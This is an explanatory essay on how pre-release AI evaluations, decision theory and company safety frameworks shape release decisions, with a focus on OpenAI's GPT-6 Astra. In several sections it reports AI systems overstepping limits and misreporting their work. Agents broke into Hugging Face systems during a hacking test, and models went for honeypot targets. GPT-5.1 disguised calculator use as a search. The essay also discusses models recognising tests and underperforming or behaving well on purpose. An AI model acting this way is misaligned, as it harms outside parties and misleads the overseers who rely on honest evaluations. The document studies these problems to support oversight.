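# How pre-deployment evaluations contribute to decisions to release AI systems

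## What is tested before release, and what else enters the decision

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model before its developer releases it or deploys it widely among its own staff. Testers may measure what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers run these tests themselves and also give some outside evaluators (government institutes, non-profits and specialist companies) early access. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a report released with the model, and cite them as part of the reason for releasing the model, delaying it or restricting who may use it.

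A given test result may not have changed the release decision. The executives who make that decision also consider the launch date, competitors and perhaps a lawsuit, and they may have formed a view of the model before the tests began.

### The main kinds of test

Tests of dangerous capabilities are meant to show whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computers. The cheapest method is a fixed set of questions with automatic grading. In an agent test, evaluators give the model tools and a longer task, such as finding a file hidden on a target machine. Experts may also probe the model by hand, and in an uplift study researchers compare people who attempt a task with and without the model's help. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its guide to the subject that all of these tests are proxies. Researchers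 don't carry out a biological attack to see whether the model helps, so they measure something related, such as how long a volunteer takes to write a plan. A model may also supply a dangerous fact that any search engine would have supplied.

Time limits how much testing anyone can do before release. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute described tiered testing: automated tests that take a few days, then more manual work if those produce surprising results, then full expert probing that can last several weeks. The institute said it was an open question how often the quick tests miss what the slower ones would have found.

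Tests of behaviour and alignment check what a model does when acting on its own, and whether that matches what its developers and users want. OpenAI built one after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Testers gave models the hardest tasks from that evaluation and placed a "honeypot" nearby, a tempting target in the security infrastructure that the model was not supposed to touch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the target in 56% of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The company also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks of the sort its own staff assign, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, a model may recognise such tests and behave better during them. OpenAI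 acknowledged this in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and six days after the release it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Evaluators test safeguards by writing jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals, and counting how many succeed. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's advantage. In one jailbreak test in the system card, attacker models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were likely to do worse. As a partial check, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of Astra's training. A harder version of the test gives the attacker many attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

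### From the test team to the executives

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that the hacking ability of its model Astra might have reached the level it calls Critical, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Critical is the higher of two levels in the company's safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards dangerous abilities require. One way for a model to reach it in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance.

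In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score was hard to interpret because the answers may have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI's staff assembled 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and it also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

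Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, findings of this kind go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership, rather than the testers or the advisory group, then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

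In Astra's case, OpenAI delayed parts of development and release, trained the model to refuse more, added monitoring that can stop it mid-task, and withheld its most advanced hacking functions from most customers. The system card, published on the day of the launch, 3 September, is OpenAI's own account of the evidence behind a decision it had already made. *Path to Astra* covers the finding and the outcome, but not what the advisory group recommended or what the executives had intended before they saw the tests.

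### Why "released or not" is too coarse

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a release decision as determining whether a model becomes available, how, and under what conditions. A developer can release a model to everyone or widen access gradually. It can keep the model on its own servers, where it can monitor users and cut off their access, and it can admit only vetted users. It can also add safeguards first, delay the release, or decide not to release the model.

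A developer often combines several release options. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers within days. It limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Counting this as a single release would hide these differences in access. Anthropic and Google also reserve their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users, according to the analyst firm Futurum Group in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

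Small changes to a release can matter even when the launch goes ahead, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 shows. Tests had found that the model and its cheaper counterpart resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. It also planned to limit the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller, separately approved group. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the system card passages that describe both changes.

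A developer that withholds a model may still plan to build on it. Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* that OpenAI cancelled the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 but hoped to build later models on the same base.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, argues that an unreleased model on a company's computers already carries risks. Thieves may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may act against instructions while staff are using it for research. A test just before launch comes too late to address any of these risks. The Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing, supports this argument.

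OpenAI has since begun requiring Astra-based models to pass an alignment evaluation before even its own staff may use them. The models then go through a period of restricted use before the company makes them widely available as coding agents. Work that did not meet the new safeguards had to stop until it did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate precautions. Outsiders see little of the first two. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers have become more open about public releases, but that far less is known about how they decide on internal ones. Some effects of testing will therefore be invisible outside the company.

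### What else the executives weigh

OpenAI has described its safety evaluations as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", as quoted in the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The other parts are easy to name, but it is hard to judge how much each one matters.

Launch dates and money also enter the decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and news of the cancellation broke on 28 September, the day before the company's annual developer conference, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra and a 5.5-point lead over a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on a test of professional work. These claims suggest what a company forgoes when it delays a release.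 Safeguards also have commercial drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that its expanded internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it monitors, and it warned customers that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Developers also face legal and political pressure. In the week of the GPT-6.1 cancellation, a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. Incidents matter too, and they tend to coincide with test results. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August after both the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Either might have been enough to prompt the pause, but the sequence of events alone doesn't show what role each played.

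Executives' existing beliefs also affect the decision, and they are the easiest input to overlook. A new model is usually a stronger version of the last one. OpenAI had treated its models as highly capable in cybersecurity since February 2026 and had tightened the safeguards with each launch, so a strong result for Astra was expected, though the size of the jump may have been a surprise. By November, GPT-6.2's predecessor was already rated Critical, and Mowshowitz responded "To be expected" to the announcement that GPT-6.2 was even more capable at cyber tasks. An accurate and important result can leave a decision unchanged because the company had already planned for it.

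### Counterfactual contribution

The counterfactual contribution of a result is the difference between the decision a company made and the decision it would have made without that result, though "without that result" can mean several things.

Take an invented case. A company plans to launch a model called Heron on 1 June. Heron's predecessor was already good at breaking into computers. In May an outside team tests Heron and reports that it can get into well-defended systems, and that a simple trick defeats the filter meant to block such requests. The company repairs the filter, moves the launch to 22 June and offers the hacking functions to vetted customers only. Suppose we could also know what it would have done otherwise:

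| Situation | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The team reports both problems (what happened) | Launches on 22 June with a repaired filter; hacking functions for vetted customers only |
| The same team finds nothing wrong | Launches on 1 June; hacking functions for everyone |
| Nobody tests Heron | Launches on 1 June with the faulty filter; hacking functions for vetted customers only, because the predecessor had worried the executives |
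| A second team does the work instead and finds the same problems a week later | Launches on 29 June with a repaired filter; hacking functions for vetted customers only |

Compared with a different result, the findings appear responsible for the delay, the repair and the restriction, which shows how sensitive the company was to what the team found. Compared with no evaluation, the evaluation accounts for only the repaired filter and the three weeks it took, because the executives would have imposed the restriction anyway. This second comparison gives the counterfactual contribution as defined above. Compared with the evaluator who would have stepped in, the first team contributed only a single week, because the second team would have brought about the same repair.

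All three answers are correct, but to different questions. A company deciding whether to test at all needs to compare testing with not testing. Someone funding a particular team needs to compare that team with its likely replacement. Knowing that the tests found a dangerous ability and that the company restricted access isn't enough to support any of the three answers, because we also need to know what the company would have done otherwise.

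In practice, replacements are rarely as exact as Heron's second team. Outside evaluators of GPT-6.2 Astra disagreed about biology, where Sequitur Research found large improvements over the previous model and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Swapping one evaluator for another might have changed what was reported as well as when. The AI Security Institute has said that it tries to work in areas where it won't duplicate others' work, which is one way to increase the difference in the third comparison.

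A clean result can also contribute to a release decision. If the team testing Heron had found nothing wrong, the executives would have dropped a planned restriction and given every customer the hacking functions. GPT-6 Astra may be a real example. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had an obvious reason to hold back its next model, and its case for release included the honeypot test, in which Astra made no attempt on the forbidden targets. If the executives would have waited without that evidence, it changed the decision as much as a bad result might have, but *Path to Astra* does not establish whether they would have. A test can also make a decision worse. Later that September, the AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains. If the honeypot test gave too favourable a picture,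 it may still have contributed to the release.

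## When a test result can change a decision

Counterfactual contribution concerns a decision already made. Decision analysts ask much the same question before running a test. They list the possible results, work out what the decision-maker would do after each one, and estimate how much better off that person would be, on average, than if they had decided without the test. They call this average gain the value of information. If every possible result would lead to the same decision, the value is zero, no matter how accurate the test is or how alarming its results.

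### Putting a number on a test

The standard formulas come from *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961). Its examples are commercial and medical, such as whether a buyer should accept a batch of parts or a clinic should switch to a new drug, but a release decision has the same structure.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model that may have a serious flaw. Releasing a safe model gains 100, releasing a flawed one loses 600, and holding the model back gains nothing. The unit could be millions of dollars, and for now the company counts harm to everyone, including people who never use the product. If p is the probability of a flaw, the expected value of release is 100(1 − p) − 600p, or 100 − 700p. This is zero when p is 100/700, about 0.14, which is the company's action threshold. If p is higher, the company does better to hold the model back.

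The staff put the probability of a flaw at 0.10. Release is then worth 30, so without a test they release.

If they could learn for certain whether the model was flawed, they would release it nine times out of ten and otherwise hold it back, which is worth 90 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 90 − 30 = 60, and no real test of this model can be worth more.

Now suppose the company has an imperfect test, which catches 80% of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 models like this one, 10 would be flawed and 90 safe. The test would flag 8 of the flawed models and 9 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a probability of 8/17, or 0.47, of being flawed. That is well above the action threshold, so the company holds back. Of the 83 models that pass, only 2 are flawed, so the company releases a model that passes. Its average payoff with the test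 is (81 × 100 − 2 × 600)/100 = 69. The test therefore raises the average payoff by 69 − 30 = 39, and it changes the decision 17% of the time.

In general terms, let u(a, θ) be the payoff from action a when the true state of affairs is θ, let z be the test result, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. Then:

Value of perfect information = E[max over a of u(a, θ)] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

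Value of an imperfect test = E[max over a of E(u(a, θ) given z)] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of the test from the second figure to get the test's net gain. For an AI developer, delay may be a large part of that cost. If testing delayed the launch long enough to cost 45, this company would do better to release the system untested.

The expected value of a test is different from the value of a particular result. In the example, a clear result is worth nothing because the company was going to release anyway, so the test's entire expected value of 39 comes from alarms. The engineer Ronald Howard made a related point in *Information Value Theory* (1966), that how much an uncertainty matters to someone depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities.

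### Why free evidence should not hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A.J. Ayer asked why a person betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. The statistician I.J. Good answered with a proof ten years later. Torsell (2024) sets out the argument in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and traces earlier versions of it, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

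The proof is easy to follow with the company's numbers. Each entry below is a payoff multiplied by the probability of that result.

| Choice | Alarm (17%) | Clear result (83%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release whatever happens | −39 | 69 | 30 |
| Hold back whatever happens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the result, then choose | 0 | 69 | 69 |

Someone who decides before the test has to pick one of the first two rows, while someone who waits can take the better entry from each column. The sum of those better entries is always at least as large as the total of either row, and it equals the larger total only when one action is at least as good as the other after every result. So a free test can't lower the expected payoff, and it raises it only if some result would change the choice.

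The test's benefit is only an expected value. On 9 occasions in 100, the company holds back a safe model and ends up 100 worse off than if it had not run the test. Good's argument also assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable the test is and revises their beliefs to match.

### The range of beliefs in which testing pays

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower "testing" threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper "test-treatment" threshold. The test can change whether the patient is treated only if the probability is between the two.

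The formulas appear in de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. To apply them to a release, read "disease" as a flaw and "treat" as holding the model back. Write G for the gain from a safe release, L for the loss from a flawed one, s for the share of flaws that the test catches and f for its rate of false alarms:

Action threshold = G / (G + L)

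Lower limit for testing = fG / (fG + sL)

Upper limit for testing = (1 − f)G / ((1 − f)G + (1 − s)L)

With the company's numbers, the lower limit is 10/490, about 0.02, and the upper limit is 90/210, about 0.43. The table shows four starting beliefs and gives in brackets the probability of a flaw after each result.

| Probability of a flaw before testing | Choice without a test | After an alarm | After a clear result | Value of the test |
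|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Release | Release (0.07) | Release (0.002) | 0 |
| 0.10 | Release | Hold back (0.47) | Release (0.02) | 39 |
| 0.30 | Hold back | Hold back (0.77) | Release (0.09) | 27 |
| 0.50 | Hold back | Hold back (0.89) | Hold back (0.18) | 0 |

In the first row, a company that begins by thinking a flaw very unlikely gets an alarm and releases the model anyway. Given the company's beliefs, this is the right choice, even though it looks like negligence to an outsider. At that starting point most alarms are false, and acting on them would lower the company's average payoff from 93 to about 88. The test therefore adds no value to this decision. Perfect information would still be worth 6, so the problem is that the test is too weak to overcome the prior belief. Whether such a low prior was justified is a separate question, and critics of a release may do better to challenge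 the prior than to complain that the executives ignored the test.

In the third row, the company would have held the model back if it had run no test, so here the clear result has value, and it changes the decision 69% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's clean result in the honeypot test would be an example if OpenAI's executives would otherwise have waited.

The test's value is highest, at 60, when the prior equals the action threshold and the company has no preference between releasing and holding back. Its value falls as either choice becomes more clearly right before testing.

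The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. De Rooij and colleagues report estimates for people with HIV who might also have tuberculosis, taken from a study in which South African clinicians responded to invented cases. For an unstable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis of the lungs, the treatment threshold was a 3.4% probability of disease, and testing made sense between 0.08% and 23%. For a stable patient, the treatment threshold was 79.6%, and testing made sense between 8.2% and 97%. The same test could therefore help with one patient but not with another who has the same probability of disease.

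People's stated thresholds may also differ from the ones their own judgements imply. When researchers calculated the tuberculosis threshold from estimates of the harms of disease and treatment, they mostly got 2–3%. When asked directly, most clinicians said they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating, and that they are also influenced by pressure on scarce resources. Executives may likewise act on different thresholds from the ones they state, but the tuberculosis studies provide no evidence about the size or direction of such gaps in AI companies.

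### When other people bear the loss

So far the company has counted all the harm from a flawed release. Suppose instead that it bears only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation, while other people bear the rest. A flawed release now loses the company 60, so its action threshold rises to 100/160, about 0.63.

The prior is still 0.10, and an alarm still raises the probability of a flaw to 0.47. But 0.47 is now below the threshold, so the company releases the model even after an alarm, expecting to gain about 25. For everyone combined, the same release has an expected loss of about 229. The test is worth nothing to the company, although it would be worth 39 to a decision-maker who counted the whole loss.

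This failure can happen without dishonesty. The testers may do excellent work, the company may publish the warning in full, and the executives may understand it perfectly. A more accurate description of the danger may not help if the executives have already factored the danger into their decision at a tenth of its actual size.

One change that would help in this example is to make the company bear more of the loss. Once its share exceeds about 19%, the alarm starts to affect its decision, because avoiding 8 flawed releases then saves it more than it loses by forgoing 9 safe ones. Liability law could raise the company's share. Written thresholds in company policy could have a similar effect if they require executives to withhold a release at a lower probability of a flaw than their own interests would suggest.

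The other is to reduce false alarms. If the test still caught 80% of flaws but raised false alarms on only 5% of safe models, the probability of a flaw after an alarm would be 0.64. That is just above the company's threshold, so the company would not release the model. With this modest technical improvement, a test that had no effect on the company's decisions would prevent most of the harmful releases.

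### Comparing two tests

Which of two tests is better can depend on who is deciding, even when one is more accurate. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one test is at least as good as another for everyone. He counted a test as at least as informative as another if someone who had only the first test's results could imitate the second's by adding random noise. Anyone who uses results sensibly should then do at least as well with the first test, whatever their prior and whatever they stand to gain or lose. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if every such person would do at least as well with the first test, the second must be a noisy version of it.

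Suppose, for instance, that someone at the company throws away half of the test's alarms at random. The test now catches 40% of flaws and raises false alarms on 5% of safe models. Nobody should prefer this degraded version to the original, even though its false-alarm rate is lower.

Many pairs of tests can't be ranked this way. Compare the original test with a stricter one that catches only 50% of flaws but raises false alarms on just 1% of safe models. Neither is a noisy version of the other, so which is better depends on who is using it:

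| Decision-maker | Value of the original test | Value of the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the whole loss, prior 0.10 | 39 | 29 |
| Counts the whole loss, prior 0.01 | 0 | 2 |
| Bears a tenth of the loss, prior 0.10 | 0 | 2 |

If the public made the decision itself, it would prefer the original test. If the company that bears a tenth of the loss decides, the public is better off with the stricter test, because the company acts only on alarms from that one. Acting on them produces a total gain of 29 for everyone together. Test designers who aim only to miss as few dangers as possible may produce alarms that decision-makers have reason to ignore.

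### How informative real evaluations are

The catch rate and false-alarm rate in the example are invented. Medical researchers can measure such rates. De Rooij and colleagues cite rapid tuberculosis tests that detect 73–91% of cases and correctly clear 96–98% of people without the disease, judged against laboratory culture of the bacterium. AI evaluators have no such standard for catastrophic flaws, and calculating the rates from real cases would require many disasters. They do have indirect evidence about particular weaknesses and some measurements of more ordinary misbehaviour.

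One weakness of evaluations is poor elicitation, which means failing to get a model to show the best it can do. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory errors called buffer overflows in a benchmark of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools and surrounding software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that success on a test shows a model has at least that much ability, but failure doesn't rule out greater ability.

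This makes an alarm stronger evidence than a pass. For example, a test that catches only 40% of flaws but never raises a false alarm can stop a release at any prior, however low, because an alarm is conclusive. But a pass can lead a cautious company to release only if the prior is below about 0.22, compared with 0.43 for the original test. A demonstration of hacking ability is not quite conclusive, because the ability may cause less harm in practice than testers fear. It is still stronger evidence than a pass, which is awkward for developers because they often need tests to support a case for release.

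Overrating a weak test can be worse than having no test. Say the prior probability of a flaw is 0.25, high enough that the company would hold back without a test. The company believes its test catches 80% of flaws, with the usual 10% false alarm rate, so a clear result would lower the probability to 0.07 and the company would release. If the test catches only 40% of flaws because of poor elicitation, the probability after a clear result is actually 0.18, and the company should hold back. It expects an average gain of 37.5 from using the test but makes an average loss of 22.5. This doesn't contradict Good's proof, because the company hasn't met the proof's conditions.

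A model that recognises tests may weaken them in a less noticeable way. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model could deliberately perform badly when it detects a test for a dangerous ability, or behave well when it detects a honeypot. They accept that a honeypot can expose misbehaviour but argue that passing one is never strong evidence of good intentions. The danger is greatest if the models with the worst flaws are also the best at spotting tests, because the tests would then be least likely to catch them.

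OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports how often GPT-5.2 identified conversations as tests when staff asked it to classify them. It labelled ordinary user traffic as a test 5.4% of the time, and traditional evaluations, made up mostly of artificial examples, almost every time. This recognition gives evaluators less reason to trust a clean result, although it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests.

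The company responded by making the test look like normal use. Staff take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's reply and have the new model write another. They count the new replies that show undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tool use or producing forbidden sexual content. After release, they make the same count on real traffic and compare the two. GPT-5.2 labelled the simulated conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, about as often as it did real ones.

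The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made equivalent predictions retrospectively for earlier GPT-5 models. The median error across all these predictions was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors could be roughly ten times greater, and OpenAI accepts that even occasional errors of that size make the method less trustworthy for release decisions. Most of the error seemed to come from imperfect simulation rather than from changes in what users asked, which is encouraging because engineers can work on the simulation.

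OpenAI also compared the simulation method with the deliberately difficult prompts it uses for system cards and launch decisions. For behaviours whose rate changed substantially after release, the simulation better predicted both the direction of the change and the eventual rate. The difficult prompts serve partly as a stress test, so forecasting is not their only purpose, but the result suggests caution about reading a system card's failure rates on them as forecasts of what users will encounter.

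Whether an error of a factor of 1.5 matters depends on how close the estimate is to the limit a company would accept. If the limit for a certain behaviour is 20 in every 100,000 messages, an estimate of 5 is low enough to settle the matter, but with an estimate of 15 the true rate could be above 20. The simulation may also find problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI reports that it would have revealed "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The company found no other new kind of misalignment in the traffic it studied, so the evidence is a single case, identified in retrospect.

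OpenAI has since extended the method from chat to coding agents. It used 120,000 records of its employees' work with these agents to simulate the internal deployment of GPT-5.5, with another language model simulating the tools. When the tool simulator had enough background material, such as the relevant code, a second model did no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones. Outsiders can run a less accurate version with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data.

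These results don't cover the rare disaster that dominates the release example. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have only about a one-in-ten chance of including it, while a service that handled a hundred million would produce about ten such failures. OpenAI recommends adversarial testing for these cases, but there is no comparable measurement of how well that testing predicts events after release. The study is also OpenAI's assessment of its own method, and although it reports that the findings have informed deployment decisions, it doesn't identify a decision that they changed.

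### Where the calculation is less reliable

Few executives could say whether they put the probability of a serious flaw at 0.05 or 0.15 before testing. In the example, this uncertainty doesn't much affect the decision to test, because testing is worthwhile at any probability between 0.02 and 0.43. It matters more when someone later tries to work out what the test contributed, because an alarm that changed the decision if the prior probability was 0.10 would not have changed it if the probability was 0.01.

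The claim that more testing must always be welcome also faces a serious theoretical problem. Some philosophers think that a rational person with little evidence should have a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to such a person under the plausible existing rules for making decisions with ranges. In some cases that person would avoid free evidence. Still, a company that declined to test on these grounds would deserve some suspicion.

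**Contested losses.** People disagree about how bad a flawed release would be and whose losses count. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, see the need to fix all losses in advance as the main limitation of Pauker and Kassirer's approach. They instead start with the probability p that action is needed, and calculate that acting is justified if failing to act when action is needed is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as acting when it isn't.

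For the company with a prior of 0.10, the critical ratio is 9 before testing. It drops to about 1.1 after an alarm and rises to about 40 after a clear result. Without a test, a person who thinks a flawed release is 5 times as bad as needlessly withholding a safe model would release, and a person who thinks it is 20 times as bad would hold back. With a test, both would hold back after an alarm and release after a clear result, even though they still disagree about the loss. The result can't change the decision of someone whose ratio is outside the range from 1.1 to 40, such as the company that bears a tenth of the loss, whose ratio is 0.6.

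The gain from releasing a model may also rise with the risk. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes the classic medical model, in which probabilities and payoffs are independent, from cases in which they are not. AI is likely to be one of those cases. A strong hacking result may suggest both that serious harm is more probable and that the model will be unusually good at ordinary programming. Being better at programming increases the gain from releasing the model, which raises the action threshold.

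Good treated an observation as revealing the world without altering it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an essay published online, calls his conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines what the proof presupposes. AI testing can violate Good's assumption that observing changes nothing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the test itself did harm that a calculation about the release alone would leave out.

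**Repeated decisions.** A test result that is worth nothing to one release decision may still affect a later one. For the company with a prior of 0.01, one alarm raises the probability to 0.07, and the company still releases the model. If a second, independent test of the same model also raises an alarm, the probability becomes 0.39 and the company should hold back. Each test alone is worth nothing, but the two together are worth nearly 3. Raiffa and Schlaifer allow for this by analysing an experiment as a sequence, in which the first result determines whether to run the second part. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly uses quick automated tests to decide where to focus experts' time. A company may also use what it learned from one model to judge the next, if the two are similar enough.

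**Results that create new options.** So far, the company in the example could only release the model or hold it back. A good test report also explains what is wrong, which may let the company fix it. Suppose that after an alarm the company can use the report to make the model safe at a cost of 20 and still gain 80. With the original prior of 0.10 and the whole loss counted, this raises the value of the test from 39 to about 53.

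The change is larger for the two companies that ignored alarms before. The company with a prior of 0.01 now prefers the repair to an immediate release. So does the company that bears only a tenth of the loss, because it expects 80 from the repair and only 25 from releasing the model as it stands. An alarm would not have made either company cancel its launch, but both will pay for a repair if it is cheap enough.

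## How company rules and laws connect results to release

A company can decide before testing how it will respond to an alarming result. If it writes that rule down and follows it, outsiders can see what the result changed without knowing what the executives were thinking. Safety frameworks began as roughly this kind of rule. Each capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and the framework lists the safeguards the company must have once a model can do it. The frameworks in use in late 2026 leave much more to judgement than this description suggests.

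### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks by adding safeguards. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. People have to judge whether a model has reached a level and whether its safeguards are good enough, because no single score is sufficient for either decision. The Safety Advisory Group gives its view on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule it.

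In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Most of the framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company changed its practices before it had a firm finding about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited only preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical.

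By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers, so a bad result has more chances to affect the release decision. But the company said only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders can't tell which ones require that review.

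Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and uses tests with lower alert thresholds to identify models that are approaching them. If a model has reached one of the levels for misuse, the company's own governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model becomes generally available.

### What Anthropic took out of its pledge

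Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains how the original version worked. Each level of capability had a matching set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if results showed that a model had reached the next level and the matching protections weren't ready in time. On paper, this applied whatever other companies were doing.

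Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that unconditional promise with a structure that remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It has four thresholds. One covers helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and another covers helping a well-funded team make new types. A third covers AI systems with enough ability and access to sabotage important work, and the last covers the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

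None of these thresholds covers hacking, so Anthropic isn't following one when it limits its most cyber-capable configurations to vetted users.

The policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. If rivals have such models and can all make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the case that most worries the company, in which a rival is close behind and careless.

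A model also counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic finds that a model could help create a new biological weapon, it has committed to extending its existing protections and advising policymakers on the threat. It has not promised to hold such a model back if those protections turn out to be too weak, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover.

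Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones setting the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise its old promise, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. Dropping them would have required a public change to the policy, but Anthropic can now go ahead in that situation without changing it.

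In the earlier release example, if rivals would cause nine-tenths of the harm anyway, the company's calculation is the same as when it bore only a tenth of the loss, and it releases the model even after an alarm. This reasoning is more defensible than in the earlier case, because that harm would happen whether or not the company released its model. But if every developer reasons this way, they may all release models that each would have preferred nobody to release.

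Normally, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. If comparisons with rivals play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

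Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so they don't coincide with launches. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and redactions have removed important information from the public version. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic doesn't yet require them to finish before the board and the trust consider the report.

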